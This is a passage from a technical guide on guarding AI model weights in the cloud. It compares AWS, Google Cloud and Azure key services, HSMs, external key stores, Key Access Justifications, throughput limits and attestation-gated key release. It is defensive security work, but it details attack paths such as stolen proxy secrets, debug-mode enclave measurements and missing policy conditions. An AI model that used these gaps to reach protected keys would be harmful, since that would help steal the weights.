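A company that wants its own HSMs can rent a cluster of them from AWS, under the name CloudHSM, and connect it to the KMS as a key store. AWS describes the procedure:

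1. The company creates a cluster with at least two HSMs in different data-centre zones. The cluster has to be in the same account as the key store, so in the example it belongs in the key account.
2. The company creates a user called "kmsuser" in the cluster and gives the password to the KMS.
3. The KMS logs in as kmsuser, changes the password and stays logged in.
4. When somebody creates a root key in this store, the cluster generates a 256-bit key that nobody can export.

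From then on, the root key works like any other KMS key. WeightLoader needs the same permissions, and an attacker who meets the conditions in the key policy gets the same data keys.

The main change is that the company controls the HSMs. It sets the administrator's password and manages the cluster's users, keys and backups. According to an answer in *Amazon CloudHSM security dubt*, on AWS's forum, nobody at AWS can access a cluster's main key because only the customer knows the administrator's credentials. A key store weakens that separation, because the KMS has its own login and can use the root keys, though not copy them, while it is connected. The company can disconnect the store at any time, which blocks all use of its keys through the KMS. AWS lists, as one reason to choose this option, that the company can also audit the use of its keys independently of the KMS and AWS's standard logs.

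A cluster creates another way to use the key. Its administrators can disconnect the key store, change kmsuser's password and log in as kmsuser. They couldn't export the root key, but they might be able to decrypt with it directly, without a key policy check. The company would probably notice, because its servers couldn't load the weights while the store was disconnected. Still, the company has to guard the cluster's administrators as closely as KeyCustodian.

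According to AWS, CloudHSM can require a quorum of users to approve user management and some operations with a particular key, including unwrapping another key. A quorum for unwrapping would limit the use of a key as well as its administration. This doesn't suit inference servers that unwrap thousands of data keys a day, and the KMS uses CloudHSM through a login that needs no person present. But a company could protect an archive of old weights with a CloudHSM key outside the KMS and require two people to approve each unwrapping.

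### Google's shared and single-tenant HSMs

On Google Cloud, a company chooses HSM protection when it creates a key. The ordinary version, in which many customers share the HSMs, needs no maintenance by the customer. Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* describes what happens when a server reads one of the company's files, once Cloud KMS has checked the service agent's permission as it would for a software key:

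1. Cloud KMS fetches the root key from its database, in a wrapped form that only an HSM can open, and sends it to the HSM with the data key.
2. The HSM checks that nobody has altered the wrapped root key, opens it, decrypts the data key and returns the result.

All permission checks happen before the request reaches the HSM, which accepts requests only from Google's HSM service. StorageReader therefore gets plaintext weights whether the root key is in hardware or software.

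Google's engineers run the shared HSMs. Changing a device's configuration requires several engineers, technicians in the data centre can't access the configuration or the storage, and the devices accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. Google says its procedures prevent operators from using or extracting customers' keys. Customers can verify part of this because the HSM issues a statement about each key, with signatures that trace back to both Google and the manufacturer. The statement confirms that the device is genuine and that the key is non-extractable, but it doesn't show who has used the key.

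A company can also pay for a single-tenant HSM instance, a set of sections of the devices reserved for one customer. Google still looks after the hardware, but the company's own administrators have to approve changes to the instance. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*, there must be at least three administrators, and at least two must approve each change. Each administrator has a private key, created outside Google Cloud and preferably stored on a physical token. One person proposes a change, enough administrators sign it, and somebody with a separate role carries it out within 24 hours of the proposal.

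The quorum must approve actions such as disabling the instance, deleting it or replacing an administrator's key. Disabling the instance revokes Google's access and makes every key in it unusable. But Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* says that creating a key doesn't require a quorum, and that programs then use the key like any other. An administrator of the key project could therefore allow a new principal to decrypt without approval from any of the people who hold tokens.

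### Azure Key Vault Premium and Managed HSM

Azure Key Vault's Standard tier protects keys with software, and its Premium tier keeps them in HSMs that many customers share. Microsoft runs these HSMs and controls the root secrets that protect them. Azure roles control access to a Premium key, as they do for any vault, so someone who takes over the subscription can give themselves permission to decrypt.

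Azure Managed HSM is a separate product that gives one customer its own cluster. Microsoft still operates the hardware, but the cluster depends on a security domain, an encrypted file that another HSM would need in order to take over the cluster's keys. The company creates it when it activates the cluster:

1. It generates at least three RSA key pairs, each with a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. Microsoft advises doing this on a computer with no network connection or in an HSM on the company's own premises.
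2. It uploads the public keys and sets a quorum, such as two out of three.
3. It downloads the security domain and stores it apart from the private keys.

Microsoft can't decrypt the company's keys or recover the cluster without the security domain, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. To recover, the company starts a new Managed HSM in a special mode and downloads a public key from it. A quorum of key holders opens the security domain and re-encrypts it for the new HSM. The company can then restore a backup of its keys there. An attacker who had the security domain, enough private keys and a backup could in principle do the same, so the company should give the private keys to different people in different places.

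Managed HSM controls everyday decryption through its own roles, which are separate from those of the Azure subscription, and the key holders take no part in it. Microsoft says that permission to manage the HSM as an Azure resource gives no access to its keys. Someone who takes over the key subscription therefore can't decrypt, or let anyone else decrypt, without also taking over an identity with a role inside the HSM. Those identities still log in through the tenant's directory, so an attacker who controls the whole tenant may be able to take one over.

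These roles improve on Key Vault Premium, but the company gets the full benefit only with client-side encryption. With server-side encryption, it has to give a role to Azure's managed identity, and Azure then uses that identity to decrypt data for every permitted reader.

The table compares the six options.

| Option | Who administers the HSMs | Can the provider's staff extract a root key? | What takes several people's approval |
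|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, standard key | AWS | No, by design | AWS's changes to the HSMs |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | The customer, on AWS's hardware | No, by design, though the KMS can use the key while connected | Managing users and some direct uses of keys, if the customer requires it |
| Google Cloud HSM, shared | Google | No, by design | Google's changes to the HSMs |
| Google Cloud HSM, single-tenant | Google and the customer together | No, by design, though Google's service can use the key while the instance is enabled | The customer's changes to the instance, as well as Google's to the HSMs |
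| Azure Key Vault Premium | Microsoft | No, by design, but Microsoft controls the root of the protection | Nothing on the customer's side |
| Azure Managed HSM | The customer's own administrators, on Microsoft's hardware | Not without the customer's security domain | Recovering the keys in another HSM |

In every row, one person with the right permissions can add a principal to those allowed to decrypt. A company that wants two people to approve such a change has to arrange that itself. For example, it could let only an automated system take on KeyCustodian's role, and have that system accept only changes that a second person has reviewed.

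### What an HSM adds against each attacker

An attacker with a customer's credentials can't export an ordinary KMS key in plaintext, even when Google Cloud or Azure protects the key with software rather than an HSM, because customers have no command to do so. HSMs therefore mostly protect against people inside the provider's systems.

Moving the root key from software to an HSM does not change what an intruder with read access can do, because the permission checks stay the same.

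The same is usually true of an intruder with administrator access. Managed HSM is an exception if the company encrypts its weights before upload but keeps the HSM in the same subscription as the files. An administrator of that subscription could give themselves permission to use a key in Key Vault Premium, but not one in Managed HSM.

An intruder in the workload can get all 400 data keys unwrapped, because the server's role is allowed to use the root key. Once the company has removed the intruder and changed the role's credentials, the intruder can't unwrap the data keys for later checkpoints. An ordinary KMS key gives the same protection as long as nobody copies it from the provider's systems.

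An HSM makes some attacks by a provider insider much harder. A corrupt employee who can read a server's memory or a database of wrapped keys doesn't get the root key, and would need colleagues' help to change the HSM. An outsider such as Storm-0558 couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere two years later. But an attacker who controlled the software that checks permissions could send the HSM requests that looked authorised, and it would decrypt the data keys. A government could also order the provider to decrypt the files through its own service, without asking for the key. Single-tenant HSMs and customer-owned clusters don't prevent this while the provider's KMS can use them, which is one reason some companies keep their HSMs outside the provider.

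## External key stores: keys held outside the cloud provider

The HSMs in a provider's KMS carry out every decryption that the KMS authorises. A company that wants to be able to refuse individual requests can keep its root key in a key manager outside the provider and have the KMS call that manager whenever it needs the key. This manager can be an HSM in the company's own building or a service run by a security vendor. AWS introduced this arrangement in 2022 as external key store (XKS). Google Cloud's version is Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM), and Microsoft opened a preview for Azure in July 2026.

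### One decryption through an AWS external key store

On AWS, the KMS communicates with the key manager only through a proxy, a program that the company supplies and runs. The proxy translates the KMS's requests for whichever key manager the company has chosen. The company creates a 256-bit key in the key manager and then, in the key account, creates a KMS key that refers to it. S3 and the inference servers use this KMS key like any other.

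AWS's *External key stores* describes the sequence. If the files use server-side encryption, a server reads one of them like this:

1. The server, acting as WeightLoader, asks S3 for the file. S3 checks the storage permissions and sends the file's encrypted data key to the KMS.
2. The KMS checks that the key policy and WeightLoader's IAM policy allow decryption.
3. The KMS sends the encrypted data key to the proxy, together with the external key's identifier and some details about the caller. It signs the request with a secret that it shares with the proxy.
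4. The proxy verifies the signature and should reject any request more than five minutes old. If the company has set rules of its own, the proxy applies those too.
5. The key manager decrypts with the external key. The result is still encrypted under a second key, which only the KMS has.
6. The proxy returns the result to the KMS, and the KMS removes the remaining layer inside its own HSMs.
7. The KMS gives the plaintext data key to S3, which decrypts the file and sends it to the server.

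The weights never pass through the proxy, so the company needs only a modest connection to AWS. But if the proxy refuses the request or doesn't respond, S3 can't decrypt the file.

### Why neither side can decrypt alone

The two layers in steps 5 and 6 come from the way AWS protects a new data key. When somebody stores a file, the KMS generates the data key $k_i$ and encrypts it under key material $A$, which belongs to that one KMS key and stays in AWS's HSMs. The key manager then encrypts the result under the external key $X$. S3 stores

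$$E_X\big(E_A(k_i)\big)$$

beside the file. AWS can't remove the outer layer without the key manager. The company can remove it but is left with $E_A(k_i)$, which only AWS can decrypt.

AWS says the double encryption is meant to be at least as strong as encryption under a standard KMS key, even if the customer's key manager encrypts badly. Because of the inner layer, the key manager also never receives a plaintext data key. A vendor that runs the manager for the customer, or an intruder in the vendor's systems, therefore can't decrypt the weights even with a copy of the ciphertext.

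The inner layer also limits the damage if someone steals the secret that signs requests. AWS warns in its proxy specification that anyone with this secret can successfully call the proxy. A thief who also had the 400 encrypted data keys could use the proxy to remove the outer layer from each, but would still need AWS to remove the inner one. Connecting the external key to a KMS key in the thief's own AWS account wouldn't help, because that KMS key would have different material in place of $A$. The main remaining risk is that the thief has an accomplice inside AWS who could remove the inner layer.

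That secret became more important in 2026. Previously, a proxy could also require the KMS to present a certificate, which would stop a thief who had only the secret. According to AWS's *Control access to your external key store*, AWS can no longer get suitable certificates because of a change in Google Chrome's rules for certificate authorities. Since June 15, 2026, a proxy that still requires one can't communicate with the KMS.

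Double encryption also ties the company to AWS. Even with the external key and a full copy of the encrypted files, the company can't decrypt them outside AWS, so an external key doesn't replace a separate backup of the weights.

### What the proxy knows about the caller

A thief who uses one of the company's own identities sends requests that look legitimate to the KMS. An external key stops such a thief only if the proxy has rules of its own, which AWS permits but doesn't require. These rules work independently of key policies, IAM policies and grants. The proxy can base them on the details that the KMS sends with each request. For one of WeightLoader's reads through S3, they would look roughly like this:

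```json
"requestMetadata": {
  "awsPrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::333333333333:role/WeightLoader",
  "kmsKeyArn": "arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:111111111111:key/EXAMPLE",
  "kmsOperation": "Decrypt",
  "kmsRequestId": "EXAMPLE-REQUEST-ID",
  "kmsViaService": "s3"
}
```

Each request to the proxy identifies the calling role, the key, the requested operation, and the AWS service making the request on the role's behalf. The company can use the request identifier to match each entry in the proxy's log with one in AWS's.

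Two more fields can identify the private network and the network endpoint that a request came through. Under the specification, a request includes these fields only if the caller's account owns the key. In the example, the inference account uses a key that the company moved to a separate key account, so the proxy never receives these fields and can't use them to check requests.

None of these fields gives the caller's internet address or the name of the file. They identify the role but not the individual server, so 20 servers running as WeightLoader look the same to the proxy. The proxy also receives no information about the software on the server. The specification, last updated in May 2024, says AWS may add attestation values later, but AWS's current list of fields doesn't include them.

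These details are enough for a rule that lets WeightLoader decrypt through S3 and refuses everyone else. The rule duplicates the key policy, but it is stored where nobody can change it with AWS credentials alone. If an attacker takes over KeyCustodian's login and adds a new role to the key policy, the KMS accepts the role, but the proxy rejects it because it isn't on the proxy's list. The attacker would also have to break into the company's key manager. This benefit disappears if the same engineer manages both the key policy and the key manager from the same laptop, as the theft from LastPass showed.

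The rule also protects against mistakes. Someone trying to end an outage might edit the key policy to give the whole storage account access to the key. An intruder with administrator rights in that account would then get past the KMS but not the proxy.

If the key policy is correct, an external key adds no protection against a reader intruder or an administrator intruder on AWS, because the KMS rejects their requests in step 2 without forwarding them to the proxy. An external key also can't protect new checkpoints from an intruder who has changed the bucket's default encryption.

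A thief with WeightLoader's credential satisfies any rule based only on the fields above. But the proxy is the company's own software, so it can use other information. The company knows when it starts a server, so its deployment system could set the proxy to accept 400 unwraps for each new server and refuse any others, provided S3 requests each file's data key only once. A thief who tried to read the files on a day with no new servers would get nothing, and the company would find out at the first attempt. The company would have to write and maintain this system, and allow for a server that crashes while loading and restarts. The system would not stop a workload intruder from copying the weights from a server's memory.

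### Google Cloud EKM and reason codes

On Google Cloud, the outside manager knows less about who is reading. When a server asks Cloud Storage for one of the 400 files and the root key is in an external manager, the request goes through these steps:

1. Cloud Storage checks that the server's identity may read the file.
2. Cloud Storage asks Cloud KMS to unwrap the data key, using the storage project's service agent.
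3. Cloud KMS checks the agent's permission and forwards the request to the external key manager.
4. The manager checks that the company has given the Google Cloud project access to the key, and applies any other rules.
5. The manager unwraps the data key, and the result goes back through Cloud KMS to Cloud Storage, which decrypts the file and sends it to the server.

Google Cloud says it never caches or stores externally managed keys and contacts the external key manager for each request. A company can create the key in that manager by hand or have Cloud KMS create it remotely. If Cloud KMS creates it, the key material still stays in the external manager, where the company must authorise a service account from its Google Cloud project.

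The external manager therefore receives a request from the same service agent whether WeightLoader or an attacker with StorageReader's credential is reading the file. It approves both requests, so the attacker gets plaintext weights even though the root key is kept outside Google's facilities.

Google's Key Access Justifications feature provides the reason for a key request, which AWS doesn't. It attaches a reason code to every operation with an enrolled key, and the customer sets a policy on which codes to accept. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the feature works only with Assured Workloads, Google's product for customers with regulatory requirements. Cloud KMS normally enforces the policy, but for some of the strictest versions of Assured Workloads, a supported external key manager does.

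A sample policy in Google Cloud's *Configure Key Access Justifications with Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM* accepts two codes:

```json
"keyAccessJustificationsPolicy": {
  "allowedAccessReasons": [
    "CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS",
    "GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION"
  ]
}
```

Cloud KMS does not use the key for a request with any other code. The table lists the main codes and what happens when a company disallows them.

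| Reason code | When it applies | Effect of refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | Somebody uses the customer's account to reach data that its permissions allow | The customer's own service stops working |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's automated systems reorganise or optimise the data | The customer's own service stops working |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | The customer has asked Google for help | Google's staff can't solve the few support cases that need the data |
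| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google is maintaining or repairing its systems | Google finds it harder to recover from outages |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is looking into security, fraud, abuse or compliance | Google can't decrypt stored data for the review |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Someone outside has made a legal demand for the data | Google can't decrypt stored data to meet the demand |

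Google Cloud warns that refusing either of the first two codes makes the service unavailable, so every usable policy accepts them. A request made with StorageReader's stolen credentials would carry the first code, because Google Cloud's *public enum AccessReason* defines that code as covering any access the customer's permissions authorise, and StorageReader's permissions authorise reading all 400 files. Reason codes are therefore useful for controlling Google's access, but not for stopping a thief who has stolen credentials.

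Some codes cover the less obvious risk that a provider insider takes over the customer's account and then acts as the customer. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* describes a request as modified if, within the past seven days, a Google administrator has reset the organisation's most powerful account or Google has used emergency access in the same project or folder. Modified requests carry different codes, and the sample policy refuses them. The company should test how this affects its own servers, because a reset it requested after losing a password could stop them from loading the weights for a week.

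A company that uses an external key manager should check the manager's default rules. An older edition of Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, the manual for one such product, says a new endpoint accepts requests from all clients and for all reasons. In the current edition, reason codes are optional, and Thales adds settings that limit which of Google's confidential virtual machines may use certain keys.

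### Azure's preview

Azure was the last of the three to offer external keys. Azure Managed HSM, which gives each customer its own cluster, can now forward requests to an HSM that the customer runs outside Azure. As on AWS, the customer supplies a proxy, and can buy one, have a partner run it, or write its own to an open specification. Unlike on AWS, Azure and the proxy must both present certificates.

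The preview is available in all public Azure regions, but customers must ask Microsoft to enable it. It supports only the key operations that Azure services need for server-side encryption with customer-managed keys. Microsoft charges nothing beyond the normal price of Managed HSM, so the company's only extra costs are its own hardware and licences. Microsoft's uptime guarantee covers the service only up to the point where Managed HSM calls the proxy.

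Azure's version has the same weakness as Google's in protecting weights from an intruder in the storage account. The managed identity unwraps one key for the whole Azure storage account, so the outside key manager can't identify who is reading or count the files they have opened. An administrator can also switch back to Microsoft's own keys.

### Does an external key protect the weights from the provider?

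Companies mostly buy external keys because of the provider insider, and security specialists disagree about how much protection they get.

The first argument for external keys is that they help protect data at rest. Suppose an AWS employee has copied the 400 files from S3's disks and the key material $A$ from the KMS's HSMs. If the company used a standard KMS key, this person could decrypt everything on their own computer. An external key adds an outer layer of encryption to all 400 data keys, which only the company's key manager can remove. Every attempt to remove it reaches a machine the company controls, so the company can log and refuse it. The company can also cut off AWS completely by turning off the proxy.

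The argument against external key stores is that the provider still handles the data keys and the plaintext whenever it encrypts or decrypts a file. On AWS, the KMS generates each data key, and S3 holds it in memory while encrypting the file. Both services handle the plaintext data key again during each read. They are designed to erase these copies, but somebody who altered the software to keep them would never need the external key $X$ again, because a data key is enough to decrypt its file. Turning off the proxy then would protect only the files whose data keys the attacker hadn't yet collected. If the company starts 20 servers a day, AWS's systems handle all 400 data keys 20 times a day, so the attacker could soon collect them all.

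The caller details don't solve this either, because the KMS writes them and the specification doesn't require the proxy to verify anything beyond the signature on the request. An attacker who controlled the KMS could label a request as coming from WeightLoader. Google's reason codes have the same weakness, because Google's systems generate them. The company could catch a false label only by comparing requests with its own records, for example by noticing 400 unwraps on a day when it started no servers.

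An external key is therefore useful against a provider that has behaved properly so far and then comes under pressure. If AWS has erased its copies of the data keys, a government that orders it to hand over stored files gets ciphertext and has to go to the company to have it decrypted. That helps only if the company is outside the government's reach or willing to fight the order in court. Google's code for third-party requests lets a customer refuse them automatically, but this depends on Google applying the code honestly. AWS doesn't give a reason for its requests, so an AWS customer can refuse them based only on who is making the request and how.

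External key stores also protect old, archived models most and the model that customers are using least. Nobody has loaded the archived models for months, so the provider has had no recent reason to unwrap their data keys. The weights of the model in use are in plaintext on servers in the provider's data centres all day, and no key manager is involved once they have loaded. Google Cloud acknowledges that its own product governs only the step from stored data to data in use.

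The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, makes a similar distinction in its *Recommendations 01/2020* (final version, June 2021). The recommendations cover transfers of personal data to countries whose authorities have excessive powers to obtain it. The board considers strong encryption effective for data that a foreign provider only stores, if the keys stay under the control of the exporter or someone it trusts in Europe or an equivalent jurisdiction. It couldn't think of any technical measure that would be effective against such authorities when a cloud service needs to process the data in the clear. Model weights aren't usually personal data, so the recommendations don't bind an AI company's choice of keys. The distinction still applies to the example, where S3 could store client-side encrypted files without access to the plaintext, but a rented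 server needs the plaintext to run the model.

### Latency, quotas and a thousand servers

Every unwrap now includes a trip out of the provider's data centre and back. If the proxy doesn't respond within 250 milliseconds, the KMS request times out and the read fails. A request on a new connection can take three round trips: one to open the connection, one to set up encryption and one for the request itself. AWS therefore recommends a round-trip time of 35 milliseconds or less between its data centre and the company's. At 35 milliseconds, the three trips take 105, which leaves 145 for the proxy and the key manager. In a sample measurement in the specification, one request took about 304 milliseconds, including 222 to set up the connection, so it would have timed out.

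AWS limits each external key store to 1,800 requests per second. AWS's *Request quotas* contradicts itself about whether customers can have this limit raised. Its introduction says every KMS quota is adjustable except the one for CloudHSM key stores, but a table further down marks the quota for external key stores as fixed. The proxy specification says customers can request a higher limit if they show that their equipment can handle the load. A company that needs a higher limit should confirm with AWS that it can get one before relying on it.

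Suppose that the company moves its service to a new region and starts 1,000 servers at once. Each opens 400 files, so the KMS has to unwrap 400,000 data keys:

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 400}{1{,}800} \approx 222 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little under four minutes. With a standard KMS key in AWS's Northern Virginia region, where an account can make up to 100,000 requests per second, the same requests would take four seconds.

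Four minutes matters only if the servers need all the keys at the start. With server-side encryption, S3 asks for each data key when a server opens that file, so the requests are spread over the whole download. If $N$ servers each download at $b$ gigabits per second, and each file contains $s$ gigabits, the number of requests per second is

$$r = \frac{N b}{s}.$$

A 5 GB file is 40 gigabits. If 1,000 servers each load files at 10 gigabits per second, together they make 250 requests per second, far below the limit, and loading the weights takes about 27 minutes regardless of the key store. At 100 gigabits per second per server, they would make 2,500 requests per second, which exceeds the limit. The external key store becomes the bottleneck at about 72 gigabits per second per server.

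How the loading program fetches each file makes a larger difference. Programs often download a big file in many pieces to save time, and S3 normally calls the KMS for each piece. The table shows the effect for 1,000 servers.

| How the servers load the weights | Unwraps | Time at 1,800 per second |
|---|---|---|
| One request per file | 400,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
| Fifty requests of 100 MB per file | 20,000,000 | About 3 hours 5 minutes |
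| One request per file, with S3 Bucket Keys at the maximum advertised saving | 4,000 | 2.2 seconds |
| Client-side encryption, with one extra key that protects all 400 data keys | 1,000 | 0.6 seconds |

Bucket keys solve the problem of load on the external key manager, but they also let S3 decrypt files for a few minutes without contacting it, so the company loses some of the control it wanted from an external manager.

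The setup in the last row of the table takes more work but suits an external key manager better. The company's program encrypts the 400 data keys under one extra key, and the KMS wraps only that key. Each server should then make exactly one unwrap request when it starts, which is much easier for the external manager to check than 400. One approval opens all the files, but a server that runs the model needs all of them anyway.

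Ordinary KMS limits apply to each calling account, but the limit on an external key store is shared by all the accounts that use its keys. A company can create up to ten stores per account and region, each with its own limit, and divide the files among them. Ten stores would cut the 222 seconds to 22 if the company's own equipment could answer 18,000 requests per second.

### When an external key is worth the trouble

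AWS advises most customers not to use its external key stores, warning that the added risk of outages and delays will "exceed the perceived security benefits". When AWS launched the feature, it quoted one of its product managers, who compared using it to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path." AWS also reported that every customer who had asked for external keys without a legal need for them eventually chose an ordinary KMS option. Microsoft similarly says that external keys are a way to meet particular regulations and do not improve basic security.

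Companies that sell key managers are more enthusiastic. In *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption*, written for the vendor Entrust, Baxter (2026) says that keeping keys under the customer's own control improves resilience. That is hard to reconcile with external key stores, where a fault in the customer's own proxy can stop its cloud services from reading their data. Both sides have a commercial interest, since AWS and Microsoft would rather have customers use their built-in key services and Entrust earns money from the alternative. But the cloud providers' warnings describe a specific failure that anyone can check against the 250-millisecond limit.

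An AI company differs somewhat from the typical customer AWS has in mind, because it has one very valuable set of files, a few programs that read them, and possibly a foreign government among its attackers. It would get some benefit from a second set of rules, enforced by the proxy, that nobody can edit from inside AWS, especially if it worries about the people who manage the key account. To get that benefit, it has to make the proxy's rules strict and have people who don't manage the key account run the proxy.

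Such a company also has a simpler option, because it controls the program that loads the weights. It can encrypt the files before upload and have the program call the company's own key manager instead of the provider's KMS. The storage service and the KMS then never handle the data keys or the plaintext on any of the three clouds. The key manager can check each server's certificate and network address, which AWS's proxy never receives, and AWS's limits on requests and response times don't apply. But the company has to build its own login system for its servers, and it loses the KMS's permission check. An external key store makes more sense for data used by the cloud's ordinary services, such as encrypted disks and databases, which can't call an outside key manager on their own.

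## Decrypted weights on servers, and releasing keys only to verified software

Separate accounts, HSMs and external key managers all control a single moment, when somebody asks to have a data key unwrapped. Once a server has its data keys, it can decrypt the weights without asking again, and it keeps them in plaintext for as long as it runs the model. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) they can't yet run a large model at the scale and speed that AI services need. (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, is now called Irregular. Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

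### Where the plaintext goes

Suppose the company encrypts its files before upload, and a server in the inference account has just started. By the time it answers its first customer, its loading program has made several copies of secret material:

1. It has received 400 plaintext data keys. It should erase them, but a badly timed crash report or memory snapshot could preserve some.
2. It has decrypted the files in the server's main memory.
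3. It may have saved decrypted files on the server's own disk, because a local cache saves downloading 2 TB again after a restart.
4. It has copied the weights into the memory of the GPUs, the chips that run the model, where they stay.

With server-side encryption, the storage service handles the data keys, but the server still ends up with the other three copies.

Encrypting the server's disk under a root key in the key account does little to protect the cached copy. When the server attaches the disk, the cloud's disk service calls KMS once to unwrap the disk's data key, then decrypts whatever the server reads. The files appear unencrypted to every program on the server. The KMS log shows the same single unwrapping whether somebody reads one of the 400 files or all of them.

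Training clusters expose the plaintext to more machines. A training run often keeps its checkpoints on a shared file system, which hundreds of machines can use like a local disk. The file system encrypts the data it stores and decrypts it for every machine that mounts the file system, and those machines need no permission on the root key. Only ordinary file permissions then keep users out of each other's files. Many of these file systems accept the user identity that each machine reports, so an intruder with full control of one machine can often pose as another user.

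### Why a workload intruder needs no key

An intruder who runs code on an inference server can copy the cached files or read the serving program's memory. An intruder who takes over the serving program gains the access it already has to the weights. None of this involves the KMS, so a strict key policy doesn't prevent it and the key account's log doesn't record it. The intruder still has to transfer 2 TB out of the building, and limits on outgoing traffic may be the only remaining defense.

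The intruder can also request the keys again, because programs on the server can use WeightLoader's credential and the KMS unwraps data keys for anyone who presents it. If the intruder copies the credential, they may be able to use it from a different machine until it expires.

Confidential computing addresses both problems. It runs software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers), the host's operating system or a person with physical access could read the weights in an ordinary server's memory. A TEE keeps its memory encrypted with keys that the hypervisor never has. It can also produce the attestation that a key service may require before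 releasing a data key.

### One exchange, from measurement to decrypted file

The evidence depends on a measurement, which is a hash of the software: a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters a single byte. In outline, a server in the example gets the data key for one file like this:

1. Before deployment, the company builds a software image containing the operating system, the loading program and the serving program. It calculates the image's measurement and adds it to the rules for the root key.
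2. The server starts from that image, and the hardware or the layer beneath the software records a measurement of what it loads.
3. The loading program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It asks the hardware for an attestation document that contains the measurement and the public key.
4. The program sends the document to the KMS, together with the file's encrypted data key.
5. The KMS verifies the document's signature, checks that WeightLoader may decrypt, and compares the measurement with the approved one.
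6. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the document, and sends back the result.
7. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the file inside the TEE.

Write $m$ for the measurement, $M$ for the set of approved measurements and $p$ for the public key. The KMS then returns

$$E_p(k_i) \quad \text{only if the signature on } (m, p) \text{ is valid and } m \in M.$$

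Signing $m$ and $p$ together ties the KMS's response to one machine. If a thief records the signed document and sends it again, the KMS returns a data key that only the original server can decrypt. Other software on the host can carry messages between the TEE and the KMS but cannot read the data key.

This stops a thief who has only WeightLoader's credential, which no arrangement of accounts could do. The thief's own laptop can't produce the right document. An administrator of the inference account can't produce it either by starting a server under the same role with different software, such as a program that uploads the weights elsewhere.

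### AWS: a condition in the key policy

AWS's KMS checks the evidence itself. It accepts evidence from whole servers and from Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside a rented server. Enclaves can't use GPUs, so a company with large models needs the whole-server option, which AWS (2025) announced in September 2025. For whole servers, the evidence comes from NitroTPM, AWS's version of a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores measurements in numbered registers and signs them.

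The company could replace WeightLoader's statement in the sample key policy with this one:

```json
{
  "Sid": "VerifiedInferenceDecrypts",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::333333333333:role/WeightLoader"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "EXAMPLE-HASH-1",
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "EXAMPLE-HASH-2"
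    }
  }
}
```

AWS recommends registers 4 and 12 for a standard start-up and register 7 for Secure Boot, which lets a machine start only signed software. For an enclave, the condition would specify the hash of the enclave's image, and AWS denies any request without a valid document from an enclave.

The condition works only with client-side encryption. With server-side encryption, S3 calls the KMS on the server's behalf and has no document from the server to send, so the KMS would refuse the request.

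The condition also applies only to the statement that contains it. If another statement, a grant, or an IAM policy lets someone decrypt without evidence, the KMS returns the data key in plaintext. AWS warns that its default key policy leaves this gap. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings for mistakes, rates a missing condition on an enclave's key as a high-severity problem because an intruder on the server that hosts the enclave could then use the key directly.

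Debug mode can open another gap, because developers can start an enclave in this mode to watch what it does, and so could an intruder. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* explains that the enclave's attestation document then contains zeros in place of the image's measurements. The company only has to make sure that nobody adds those zeros to the approved values to make a test work.

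### Google Cloud: a token for an approved container

Google's Confidential Space is a locked-down operating system that runs one container (a packaged program) inside a protected virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* distinguishes the workload's operator, who runs the machine and may have full control of its project, from the data's owner. In the example, the inference project's administrator would be the operator, and the data's owner would own the key project.

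The machine sends its evidence to Google Cloud Attestation rather than to Cloud KMS. Google Cloud Attestation verifies the measurements and issues a token describing the workload. The owner's project checks the token against a list of conditions and, if the token meets them, exchanges it for credentials that can use the key. Since July 2026, customers have also been able to have Intel verify the evidence independently, according to *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026).

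Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* is a worked example with two invented companies. Primus owns a model, and Secundus runs it on its own machines. Primus sets conditions on the exact hash of the container, the type of operating system image, and the service account the machine runs under. When Secundus tries a container of its own, Google's identity service rejects the token.

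The condition on the operating system image requires the label "STABLE", which marks production images. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed Confidential Space, found that an AWS policy without this check could let a workload on a debug image assume an AWS role and reach AWS resources. Google had documented the label, but NCC Group doubted that every reader would see why it mattered.

In Google's example, the conditions protect a service account that can read the model from a bucket. With Google's usual server-side encryption, an administrator of the storage project could give another identity permission to read the same bucket. An AI company should therefore encrypt its weights before upload and attach the conditions to the root key.

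Confidential Space also deals with some of the stray copies. It disables remote login and the feature that moves memory contents to disk. It also encrypts its temporary disk space under a key that lasts only until the next restart, so an operator who copies that disk gets ciphertext.

### Azure: the key itself leaves the HSM

Azure's feature, Secure Key Release, differs from the other two because it sends the protected key to the server:

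1. The company creates an exportable key in Key Vault Premium or Managed HSM and attaches a release policy.
2. The server, a confidential virtual machine, sends its evidence to Microsoft's attestation service and receives a token, which is valid for eight hours. The token includes a public key whose private half is in the server's TPM.
3. The server sends the token to the vault, using an identity that has permission to release the key.
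4. The vault compares the token with the release policy, encrypts the key with the server's public key, and sends it out.

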